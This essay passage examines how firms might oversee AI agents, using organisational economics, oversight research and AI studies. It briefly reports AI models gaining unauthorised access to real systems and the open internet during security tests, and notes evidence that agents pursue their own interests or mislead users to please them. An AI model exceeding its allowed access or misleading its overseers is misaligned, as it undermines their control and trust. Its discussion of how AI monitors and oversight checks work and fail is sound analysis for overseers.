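Kathleen Eisenhardt, an organisational researcher, combined Ouchi's scheme with the economics of delegation in *Control: Organizational and Economic Approaches* (1985). She treated information as something a firm can buy, for example by hiring more supervisors or improving its reporting. The firm then compares the cost of learning what the subordinate does with the cost of measuring results and tying pay to them.

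Part of the second cost comes from luck. A shop assistant on commission earns less in a wet month through no fault of his own, and most people want higher average pay in return for bearing that risk. Firms should therefore pay for behaviour when duties are easy to specify and watch, or when results are hard to measure or depend heavily on chance. Otherwise they should pay for results. Eisenhardt tested this on retail shops and found that they tended to pay salaries rather than commission where the selling job was easier to specify.

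Controlling outcomes has one less cost with AI agents, because they do not need to be compensated for bad luck. Luck still makes results harder to interpret, as it did when Leeson briefly won back his losses. Information about the agents' behaviour is also very easy to collect, because software can record every step they take. But the time of someone who can understand the record is still expensive. A manager without that expertise may learn very little from the log of an afternoon's programming.

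### Why watching can make the work worse

Watching an agent could do harm even if it took no time or money. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows this with a small model, which is easiest to follow as a story about an investor and an analyst.

The analyst must either buy a share or bet against it, and the share is equally likely to rise or fall. Half of all analysts are talented, but nobody, including the analysts, knows which. When a share is about to rise, a talented analyst always senses it. When it is about to fall, his impression is right only half the time. An untalented analyst's impression is right half the time in both cases. Every analyst wants the investor to think he is talented.

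Suppose first that he follows his impression. If the share is going to rise, he is right with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. If it is going to fall, he is right half the time. Overall he is right five times in eight.

Now let the investor see both what the analyst did and what happened to the share. If she believes that he follows his impression, she will reason like this:

- If he bought and the share rose, the chance that he is talented is ⅔.
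- If he bet against it and it rose, the chance is zero, because a talented analyst would have sensed the rise.
- If the share fell, the chance is ½ whatever he did.

Buying can therefore improve his reputation, and it never leaves him with a worse one than betting against the share would. An analyst with a bad feeling about the share will buy it anyway, and so will everyone else in his position. The analysts are now right only half the time, and the investor learns nothing about which of them are talented.

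If she sees only whether he made or lost money, he looks most talented by being right as often as possible, so he follows his impression and is right five times in eight. She gets better decisions and learns something about his ability.

The effect depends on one choice looking much cleverer than the other. In Prat's example, it disappears if talented analysts also recognise at least three-quarters of the shares that are about to fall. Watching the analyst's choices then does no harm and helps the investor judge ability. Seeing results more reliably also helps, because an analyst who copies what clever people do risks being seen to fail. The model therefore doesn't show that managers should generally ignore their subordinates' actions. The danger is greatest when a manager can see the actions but won't see their consequences for years.

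Prat cites a 1992 study which found that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds. The companies behind pension plans questioned their fund managers closely about strategy, while mutual fund investors mostly looked at yearly returns. The result is consistent with Prat's model, but other explanations are possible.

The analyst conforms because he cares about his reputation, but an AI agent has no career to protect. The result would apply to an agent only if training had given it a similar tendency to do whatever looks competent to the person grading it.

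Letting outsiders choose the measures carries a related danger. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher Nguyen describes how donors judged charities by how little they spent on overheads. Charities responded by cutting overheads, and some could no longer hire the specialists they needed. Nguyen used the rating for years and says it looked good only because "I knew almost nothing about charities". This is a problem for the view that directing outcomes is enough, because a manager who doesn't understand the work may pick the wrong results to measure. A report that "all 61 tests pass", for example, is likely to appeal to a manager who can't judge the tests.

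### Opaque people and opaque machines

Research on human decisions gives some support to the complaint that critics hold AI agents to a standard people have never had to meet. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence that human decisions are much less transparent than they seem. People act on hunches and first impressions, and the reasons they give afterwards are often not the real ones. According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

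Zerilli and colleagues conclude that decision software should only have to explain its decisions the way people explain theirs, in terms of Dennett's intentional stance. A bank might tell an applicant which facts about her counted most against the loan, without describing the calculations inside the model. This position does not go as far as the outcome view, because Zerilli and colleagues still require everyday reasons for a decision.

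In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but argues that what matters is what the hidden part might do. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar surroundings, so their hidden workings are fairly stable, alike from person to person, and safe. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. An opaque system might find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Hill applies the same standard to people. If new kinds of humans appeared as fast and varied as much as AI systems do, he would not entrust decisions to them either.

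Some of Hill's examples assume that AI could be catastrophically dangerous, but his point also holds for ordinary work. An experienced manager knows what mistakes tired bookkeepers make because she has met many of them. She has no such experience with a model released last month. She lacks behavioural understanding, but testing can supply at least some of it. Hill gives her a reason to test an agent more thoroughly than she would a new employee, but his argument does not show that she must be able to follow the agent's reasoning.

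### Accuracy before explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully know why lithium steadies people's moods. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argues against putting explanation ahead of accuracy in medicine. He quotes an older demand that an expert system show that its actions "are reasonable in terms of principles of the domain". London replies that medicine's causal principles are often incomplete or wrong, and that when they are, testing a system's accuracy matters more than being able to explain its answers.

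Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard answer in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that an accurate system helps nobody if doctors don't use it, and that doctors may prefer one they can interpret. To take invented figures, suppose a doctor alone is right 80 percent of the time. An opaque system is right 95 percent of the time, but she follows it in only half of her cases, so her patients get the right diagnosis 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 80 = 87.5 percent of the time. An interpretable system is right only 90 percent of the time, but she follows it in 90 percent of her cases, so her patients get the right diagnosis 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 89 percent of the time, which is more often than with the more accurate system.

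This reply is strongest where a person has to interpret the output and decide what to do with it. It is weaker for the billing program, which sends its reminders whether or not anybody finds it convincing. The bigger difficulty for a manager who wants to use London's argument is testing, because aspirin had a record of millions of patients and a program that an agent has just finished has none.

### Trusting a process one cannot follow

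A manager might still trust a new program because she trusts the process that produced it. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) develop this idea for computer simulations, which run too many steps for any person to check. They argue that a scientist may justifiably believe a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, someone who gets a good espresso from a reliable machine will probably get another tomorrow, while a good espresso from a bad machine is just luck.

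Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability, and all of them have counterparts in the head of billing's office:

- Verification and validation ask whether the software correctly computes what its designers intended, and whether the results match the world. She can do some validation by running the program on last year's invoices.
- Robustness analysis asks whether differently built models agree. Two flu simulations of Italy, for instance, agreed closely on when an epidemic would peak, though one infected 5 to 10 percent more of the population. She could have a second agent write the program separately and compare the two lists of customers.
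- A history of successes and failures shows how similar methods have done before. She can keep a record of the agent's earlier programs.
- Expert knowledge is a rather weak source by itself, because experts have their own quirks. She could ask a programmer what he thinks.

Each of these checks can fail. Two agents that received the same instructions might both omit credit notes, and their lists would still agree. Durán and Formanek therefore require reasons for trusting the checks as well as the simulation. They admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. In an office it usually ends with somebody who knows the work, so some domain understanding is still needed.

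Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the approach from simulations to machine learning, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies it to teams of people and AI. But any such account has to specify what a system is reliable at, an old difficulty that philosophers call the generality problem. The agent that ran Anthropic's shop might have seemed reliable there but not at the *Wall Street Journal*, and a manager has to know which of the two settings her next task resembles.

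A track record is also weak evidence about rare failures. If an agent has written 200 correct programs in a row, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If each error costs $20,000, the expected loss is up to $300 per program, even if the next task is just like the last 200.

### Who holds the view of AI agents now

Some business advisers already describe outcome control for agents. *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) distinguishes several ways of treating an agent, including as a tool, an intern or a service provider. A person who treats it as a service provider sets the outcome, the performance standards and the limits, and the agent decides how to do the work. For example, a purchasing agent might handle a whole order within targets for cost and quality, and pass unusual cases to a person. Hala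 Jalwan, whose company builds such agents and who therefore has an interest in promoting them, tells Ferrazzi and Smith that the human role becomes "more managerial, not less important".

Ferrazzi and Smith do not think this arrangement suits every task, and they warn that managers may hand over an outcome without seeing enough of the work. Their service provider is also under mild process control as well as outcome control, because it has limits and rules about when to ask for help.

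Adomaitis, an AI researcher at the Swedish research institute RISE, argues that people should be able to intervene "at the right level, at the right time" without having to approve every small step. He compares them to an experienced project manager, who can sense when a project is going wrong without knowing everything that happens in it. He also describes an experiment in which a group of agents spent two weeks building a large software product. The agents got stuck when every intermediate result had to be perfect before the next step could begin, but made progress once they could write code that was good enough and fix its faults later.

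That is a brief account of a single experiment, and the project manager's sense of trouble comes from years of projects. A newcomer to agents needs the software to show her where her attention would help. The head of billing had to respond to two approval prompts about technical steps she could not judge, but she got no prompt when the agent decided which customers counted as late, the one decision that afternoon she was better equipped to make than the agent.

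## The view that organisations and automated checks should oversee agents, not individual managers

The head of billing cannot tell whether the agent's connection to the customer database is safe, but her firm could have a security engineer set it up. The agent could work on a copy of the database, and the firm could hold the reminders for a day while an accounts clerk compares them with the ledger. People who think organisations should oversee agents argue that no single person needs to understand an agent, as long as arrangements like these reliably find and correct its errors.

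Banks have long overseen their own staff this way, using trading limits, second signatures and account reconciliation, because no manager could follow every transaction. Barings broke one of the oldest such rules when it let Nick Leeson settle his own trades.

### Why one overseer may not be enough

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents on software that helps officials make decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Some of the policies forbid decisions made solely by software, some require that officials be able to overrule it, and some call for "meaningful" human oversight. All of them assume that people can oversee the software effectively, but Green found that most of the evidence suggests they cannot. Officials tend to defer to software, and training reduces this tendency without removing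 it. When they do overrule the software, they often make the decision worse.

Green thinks the job itself is part of the problem. Agencies buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

An overseer can also make bad software easier to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that the score is useless if it changes no sentences, and that if it does change some, the judge's discretion does not correct its errors. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of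 the time. Green says the department should never have used the system, however careful its detectives were.

He proposes "institutional oversight". Before an agency adopts a system, it must justify the choice in writing and get approval from the public or an elected body. It must show how trustworthy the system is for the task and how much the task's decisions depend on individual judgement. If the system is trustworthy and fixed rules settle the matter, software should make most of the decisions, and too much human involvement may make them worse. If the system is untrustworthy and the matter needs judgement, people should decide alone. In the remaining cases, people decide by default and use the software only if experiments show that it improves their decisions.

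Green therefore keeps human overseers but requires the agency to prove that they help. The head of billing's firm could run a small version of this test by giving her twenty programs, ten of them with known faults, and checking whether she identifies the faulty ones more accurately than a coin toss would. A private firm would find it harder to copy the requirement for public approval, since the people who approve an agent there are often the people who want the savings.

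### Patrols and alarms

Political scientists had asked a similar question about the United States Congress, which delegates work to agencies full of experts and seems to spend little time watching them. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that critics were looking for the wrong kind of oversight. Congress can use "police patrols", inspecting a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. Or it can set up "fire alarms", rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress sensibly prefers alarms, because patrols take up time on work that nobody objects to and may miss the decisions that people do object to.

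Customer complaints act as a fire alarm for the billing program, whether or not the firm plans for them. A customer who is billed for money he does not owe will call, and if the firm listens, it may be able to stop the same letter from going to the next forty customers. But a customer whose bank details are exposed to outsiders does not know that anything is wrong, so the firm also needs patrols to find the harms that victims cannot see.

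Alarms can also mislead, since some customers who complain do owe the money. Lupia and McCubbins returned to the subject in *Learning from Oversight* (1994) because some scholars equated delegation with abdication while others assumed that oversight worked. How much a legislator learns from an alarm depends on what the person ringing it knows and wants, and the same is true when one AI system reports on another.

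### What a firm can put around an agent

Limits on what an agent can access work before anything goes wrong. An agent that has only a copy of the customer database cannot damage the original, whatever its reasons for trying. But somebody has to set the limits correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had reached the internet because a test environment run by another company was misconfigured.

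A firm can also extend an agent's autonomy as its record grows, though collecting enough evidence is slow. Suppose the firm will accept an expected loss of $50 per program. If an error costs $20,000, the error rate must be no higher than 0.25 percent, and the firm needs about 1,200 correct programs in a row to be 95 percent confident of that. If the agent starts with small invoices, where an error costs $1,000, the error rate can be as high as 5 percent, and the firm needs only about 60 correct programs in a row for the same confidence.

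People seem to give agents autonomy less formally than that. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of an Anthropic study from early 2026, reports that the share of coding sessions with fully automatic approval starts at about 20 percent and rises as users gain experience. The longest sessions nearly doubled in length in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The users may have had good reasons, but personal experience is a looser standard than a written record of errors.

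Audits of samples are the firm's version of police patrols. If 2 percent of an agent's programs contain a serious fault, an auditor who examines 50 at random has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. For a 95 percent chance, she needs to examine about 150. Software can sometimes check everything instead of a sample. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* that, after the security incidents, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet. No individual could have read that many transcripts, but the scan took place only after the models had reached the internet.

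Delay makes many actions reversible. Nobody can recall a sent email, but if the program holds its reminders until the next morning, the head of billing can cancel them before they go out. If the delay raises her chance of acting in time from 80 percent to 100 percent, the harm she averts rises from $320 to $400 per program, even if she gets no better at spotting faults.

Finally, a second AI can monitor the agent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), or both, and can block an action before it does harm. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that AI developers use internally.

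One reason is that no manager is going to read everything agents produce. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) notes that agents at work can pass dozens of tasks to other agents. In one comparison recounted in *Approval is not oversight* (Unless, 2026), an automated check also caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did.

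Automated review has its own problems. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* gives the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. Recording every step becomes too expensive to be practical, and the records are scattered among companies that do not share them. Monitoring may also be getting harder. Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

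In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers publish measurements of how well they oversee their agents, what share of AI research is done by AI, and how computing power is divided. It includes a snapshot of the company's own figures. Outsiders could compare the published figures from year to year and raise an alarm if necessary. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

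### Helping a weaker judge

A second AI can also help a person judge, instead of judging for her. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than either of them. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, which would give the honest side an advantage. For example, one model might tell the head of billing that her program is ready, and the other might reply by naming a customer who returned his goods and would still get a reminder. She could look up that customer to check the objection, even though she cannot read the code.

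Khan and colleagues tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about short stories. The debaters could read and quote from the story, while the judges had to choose between two answers without reading it. Human judges were right 60 percent of the time without the debate and 88 percent with it, while AI judges went from 48 percent to 76 percent. The result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable, since one of the two answers was always right and the debaters could quote a fixed text.

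Another method is to have a model write critiques. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained one to find faults in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases where the errors had occurred naturally. The model also flagged faults that did not exist, but people working with it flagged fewer of these than it did alone.

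A third method splits the task into parts that a person can check. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu et al., 2021) describes a model that summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, so that a person could judge each step without reading the book. But checking each part separately can miss a fault in how the parts fit together. The head of billing's program might record returned goods and match payments correctly, yet still chase the wrong people for money because the two parts never exchange information.

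Later work has tried to measure the limits of such help. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. They estimated that when the stronger model leads by 400 Elo points, a lead that would give a chess player an expected score of about 91 percent, oversight succeeds about 52 percent of the time in debates but only 10 percent of the time when the overseer must find a flaw planted in code. The help a weak judge gets therefore depends heavily on the task, and code review was one of the bad cases.

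A result from 2026 looks better. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic set nine Claude agents to work on better methods for training a strong model with a weaker supervisor. Researchers measure how much of the gap the strong model closes between the supervisor's score and the score it could reach with perfect teaching. The agents' methods closed 97 percent of the gap. If the supervisor scored 60 percent and the strong model could reach 80, that would mean a score of 79.4. The agents did better than the company's own researchers, at a cost of about $18,000. But this was a research problem with a score to measure success, and most managers have no such score for the work they delegate.

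### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh spent time with a team of biologists and computer scientists who test coding agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It was supposed to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent's final figures fell within the range the team had set in advance, so the automated check passed them.

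When the researchers went through the agent's steps, they found it had used a single fly to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Another task was to label when a fly's leg is on the ground and when it is swinging. The lead researcher began with a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines do not rise and fall in turn, something has gone wrong. Checking the plot takes a few seconds, and an organisation can build this kind of aid for its overseers. But it misses some errors. One programming language counts from zero and another from one. If an agent overlooks this when it moves data between them, every label shifts by one video frame, and the plot still looks plausible.

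Passi and Singh conclude that the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them should share responsibility with the user. The companies should make the agents' work easy to inspect. The organisations should decide in advance who can halt an agent, demand a rerun or see its records, and give those people the time and authority to do it. Otherwise, the user is mainly there to take the blame. Their evidence comes from people whose job was to examine agents closely, but staff in a busy office would probably have accepted the fly figures.

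The case is evidence both for and against the organisational view. A team found the error by routinely reviewing agents' steps, but its automatic check missed it. The review worked because somebody on the team knew how to analyse fly movement.

### Who checks the checker

Durán and Formanek left open the question of where the reasons for trusting a check end, and critics of the organisational view can return to it. Unless somebody understands the checker, the firm needs a second checker to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on.

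Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological content were off for 11 months in one part of its operations. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs that would have shown the problem. Anthropic later downgraded the favourable verdict it had given in February. Many people at the company understood the filters, but none of them had noticed they were off.

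Outside reviewers can help if they see enough evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal report, so they could not check its claims against the underlying evidence. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators inside the developer to test whether monitors cover every internal use, whether they would catch serious misbehaviour, and whether there are good grounds to trust them. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, carries out such evaluations and stands to gain from the proposal.

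The chain of checks does end, sometimes after only two links, because a checker can be much simpler than the thing it checks. An accounts clerk who compares the list of reminders with the ledger needs to understand only the ledger. A database permission either allows a change or refuses it, and an engineer can test which.

It is harder to stop when the checker is another large model. The firm can still test such a checker by planting known faults and counting how many it catches, much as AI companies test their monitors. If it catches 18 out of 20, its true catch rate is probably between 68 and 99 percent. Even a much larger test covers only the faults somebody thought to plant, and nobody at the firm where the head of billing works had thought of credit notes.

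### When two checks miss the same errors

Adding more checks seems an obvious remedy. If one check misses 10 percent of errors and another also misses 10 percent, one might expect both to miss only 1 percent. That holds only if their failures are unrelated. For two checks that each miss a share *p* of errors, with a correlation *ρ* (rho) between their misses, the share that gets past both is:

*p² + ρp(1 − p)*

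The *p²* term is the share of errors that both checks would miss if they were independent, and the rest is the share added because they tend to miss the same errors. With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0, 1 percent of errors get past both checks. With *ρ* = 0.5, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5 percent, so an error that one check misses has a 55 percent chance of getting past the other.

If one program in twenty has an error and each error causes $20,000 of harm, the firm expects to lose $1,000 per program without any checks. Assuming the firm corrects every detected error in time, one check reduces the expected loss to $100. A second check reduces it to $10 if the two are independent, but only to $55 if *ρ* is 0.5.

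AI models share blind spots. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. These findings make it hard to defend the assumption that *ρ* is zero, although they don't measure *ρ* itself, which depends on the task and on what each checker gets to see. The assumption is even harder to defend when the monitor is built from the same model as the agent, as many are.

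Under the formula, a weak check can also be useful if the errors it misses are different enough from those other checks miss. The head of billing misses 60 percent of serious errors. If her misses are unrelated to those of an AI reviewer that misses 10 percent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 percent. Adding her is almost as good as adding a second AI reviewer that also misses 10 percent but has a correlation of 0.5 with the first, because she knows things about her customers that neither model was told. The firm could get some of the same benefit from the second AI by giving it the returns ledger and last year's complaints instead of the agent's own summary.

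## Whether AI agents resemble human subordinates in the ways that matter

Defenders of outcome control point out that firms have always managed people whose thinking nobody could inspect. But the director who manages the head of billing has a lot of help. They share a human psychology, so he can guess what tempts her and what she finds hard. He can raise her pay or dismiss her. She has a bookkeeping qualification and a career to protect, and the law can hold her personally liable for fraud. She works at human speed, and the clerk at the next desk may speak up if she starts doing something odd.

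BCG's *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* reports that 76 percent of executives who answered a global survey see agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. Whether a firm can manage an agent like a coworker depends on how much of the director's help is still available when the subordinate is an AI.

### Guessing what a subordinate will find hard

People can anticipate each other's mistakes. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out that human errors cluster at the edges of what someone knows, get worse with fatigue, and often come with an admission of ignorance. Casinos rotate their dealers because they know when dealers are likely to make mistakes. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make errors at seemingly random points across all subjects, and express as much confidence when wrong as when right. A business owner has to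 be sure that a model "won't forget what money is" even after checking that it understands profit.

Newer measurements suggest that models' errors follow a different pattern from people's. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers were errors of perception. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions (76 percent correct) and on reasoning and language (77 percent), and best on pictures (84 percent). The models scored 98 percent on the mathematical questions and 83 percent on pictures. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so a manager who uses her own experience to guess which tasks a model will find hard will tend to get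 the order backwards. The researchers chose questions that earlier models had answered wrongly, so the scores are a poor guide to ordinary work, but the order of difficulty is still informative.

An AI agent can be good at one kind of work and very bad at another that people find easy. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96 percent on 85 visual puzzles, while the best of six models scored 11 percent. Claude Fable 5, a strong programmer, scored 3.5 percent. A manager who had watched it write code would probably not have predicted that score. Stronger models have come out since.

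Managers also look for hesitation as a sign that a subordinate may be wrong, and this signal too is weaker in AI models. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, text versions of 13 psychological tests. In one test, the subject has to say when an item matches the one a fixed number of steps back. Near-repeats fooled both people and models, but the models also wrongly reported far more repeats among ordinary items. When the tests asked for confidence, most models' ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did, and most models always placed the same bet.

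### Why one success says less about the next

A director who sees his head of billing sort out a difficult account will trust her with an easy one. This usually works because people learn skills in roughly the same order, and the hard ones build on the easy ones. A model may do well at a hard task because its training covered that task thoroughly, without the easier skills a person would have needed first. Kelly and colleagues found slight evidence of this. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or had accepted a false premise.

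People apply their usual expectations to AI anyway. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected almost 19,000 judgements. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to get a question right, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers used these judgements to calculate how well eight models would perform if people chose when to rely on them. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest for users who rely on a model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong. But its good answers had made people too confident about its answers to other questions, so it scored lowest for users who require 99 percent confidence, though the scores were close (0.379, against 0.392 for the best).

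The models of 2024 made cruder mistakes than today's, but some of the unevenness remains. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into families of four versions of the same task, with different names, wording or layout. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try, and got all sixteen tries right (four for each version) in 92.4 percent of families. For Claude Opus 5.5 the figures were 91.2 and 63.0 percent. Part of that drop would occur even if failures were random, since a model that failed once in a hundred tries would get all sixteen right only 85 percent of the time. The pattern of failures is stronger evidence of this unevenness. Among the twelve best models, in most families with any failure, the model failed on only one version and got the other three right every time.

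This means behavioural understanding requires more testing. A manager who notes that her agent "makes mistakes with dates" assumes that handling dates is one skill. If the agent handles due dates but not the dates on credit notes, she needs a separate record for each. Suppose a firm wants about 60 correct programs in a row before it trusts an agent with small invoices. If the work consists of ten kinds of job, and performance on one predicts little about performance on the others, the firm needs about 60 for each kind, or 600 in all. The record also applies only to the software setting under which it was made. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning effort from its highest level to low, the share of families it got entirely right fell from 68 to 35 percent.

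An AI agent can also know the facts and fail to act on them. *EnigmaForge* (2026) tests whether models can establish the facts of an invented world and then take the action those facts call for, sometimes without being told what the problem is. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked second at establishing facts and fourteenth at acting when the problem was unstated. The billing agent may have failed in the same way, if it read the credit notes in the firm's files and did nothing about them. But GPT-6 Astra did equally well whether or not it was told the problem, so this failure is not inevitable in AI agents.

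Professional licensing relies on the same kind of inference. An exam samples a tiny part of a profession in a few hours, on the assumption that someone who passes can do much of the rest. Passing is weaker evidence that a model can do the rest. The model may also be withdrawn within months. Before Kelly and colleagues began their final tests, Google retired a model they had used to write their questions and redirected requests to its successor.

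It is unclear how much better people are at this. In *Humanity's First Exam*, each person answered only one version of a question, once, so the results don't show how consistent people would have been across all four versions. On the questions in the final test, individual people were right 91 percent of the time, less often than the best models.

### Pay, careers and the law

Schneier and Sanders (2026) recall in *AI & Humans* that early ChatGPT users thought it did better work when offered a cash tip. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on five models, asking each difficult question 25 times under each condition. Some prompts offered the model a thousand dollars or a trillion, and others threatened to shut it down or report it to human resources. Neither the offers nor the threats made a meaningful difference overall. One threat, written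 as an email, lowered some scores because the models responded to the email and ignored the question. The tests covered only question answering, on models that are now old, but they give no reason to think that a bonus scheme would work on an agent.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025), a study of how the law of agency applies to AI, argues that incentives address the wrong problem. Employers designed them for people who could do the job but might put their own interests first, whereas an AI agent more often fails because it cannot do the job. Giving an agent self-interest so that it responds to pay would create the conflict of interest that pay is meant to solve. Fear of a lawsuit works much like pay, by giving a person something to lose.

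The firm therefore loses several means of control, but it also loses part of the problem they were meant to solve, since an agent has no job or bonus to protect. However, *Governing AI Agents* notes limited but growing evidence that agents pursue interests of their own, and even without such interests, AI systems can mislead users if training has rewarded pleasing answers. A manager who catches an employee misleading her can dismiss him and hire someone else, but if she replaces an agent with another copy of the same model, the copy will have the same tendencies.

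### A thousand copies

Suppose each of a retailer's thousand branches has to apply the same new tax rule. If one employee at each branch does it, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of getting it wrong, about ten branches will make a mistake. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so the number will nearly always be between 4 and 16.

If a thousand copies of one model do the same job, and the model misreads one rule in a hundred, all thousand branches get that rule wrong. They make no errors on the other 99, so the average is still ten errors per rule.

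Real copies fall in between, because a model does not always give the same answer twice. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks at least 30 times and separated the errors that recurred from those that varied between runs. The longer a model reasoned and the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that varied. Copies that do long jobs should therefore fail more like separate employees than copies that answer short questions do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about half of the shortfall from perfect reliability came from questions that a model got wrong on every run. The last row of the table assumes the 1 percent error rate splits the same way.

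| Who applies the rule | Average errors | Standard deviation | Chance of no errors | Chance that all 1,000 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who err independently | 10 | 3 | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| Copies that always err together | 10 | 99 | 99% | 1% |
| Copies with half of the errors shared | 10 | 70 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The employees' manager sees mistakes every time and learns what they look like. If copies always err together, their manager has a 61 percent chance of seeing no mistakes in fifty rules in a row, and may reasonably conclude that the next one doesn't need checking.

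Yet shared errors are also easy to find. If all thousand copies get a rule wrong, an accountant who checks one branch before the shops open will discover the error, and one corrected instruction will fix every copy. With employees, she would have to check every branch. The danger is greatest when nobody checks first, because then speed matters too. If the first complaint takes two days to arrive, a clerk who misunderstands credit notes and writes 40 reminders a day will have sent 80 wrong ones, whereas a program can send 3,000 before anyone has opened the first.

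Employees' mistakes are not fully independent either. If head office sends out a memo that explains the tax rule wrongly, most branches will get it wrong. But copies of an AI model tend to make the same mistakes even without such a memo, unless the firm does something to prevent it.

### Colleagues who notice and object

One way to prevent it is to use different models and let them check one another, as colleagues do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such a group adds. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *φ* (phi), they are worth

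*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent judges. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. Groups of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8, by an estimate that treats the people as interchangeable. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

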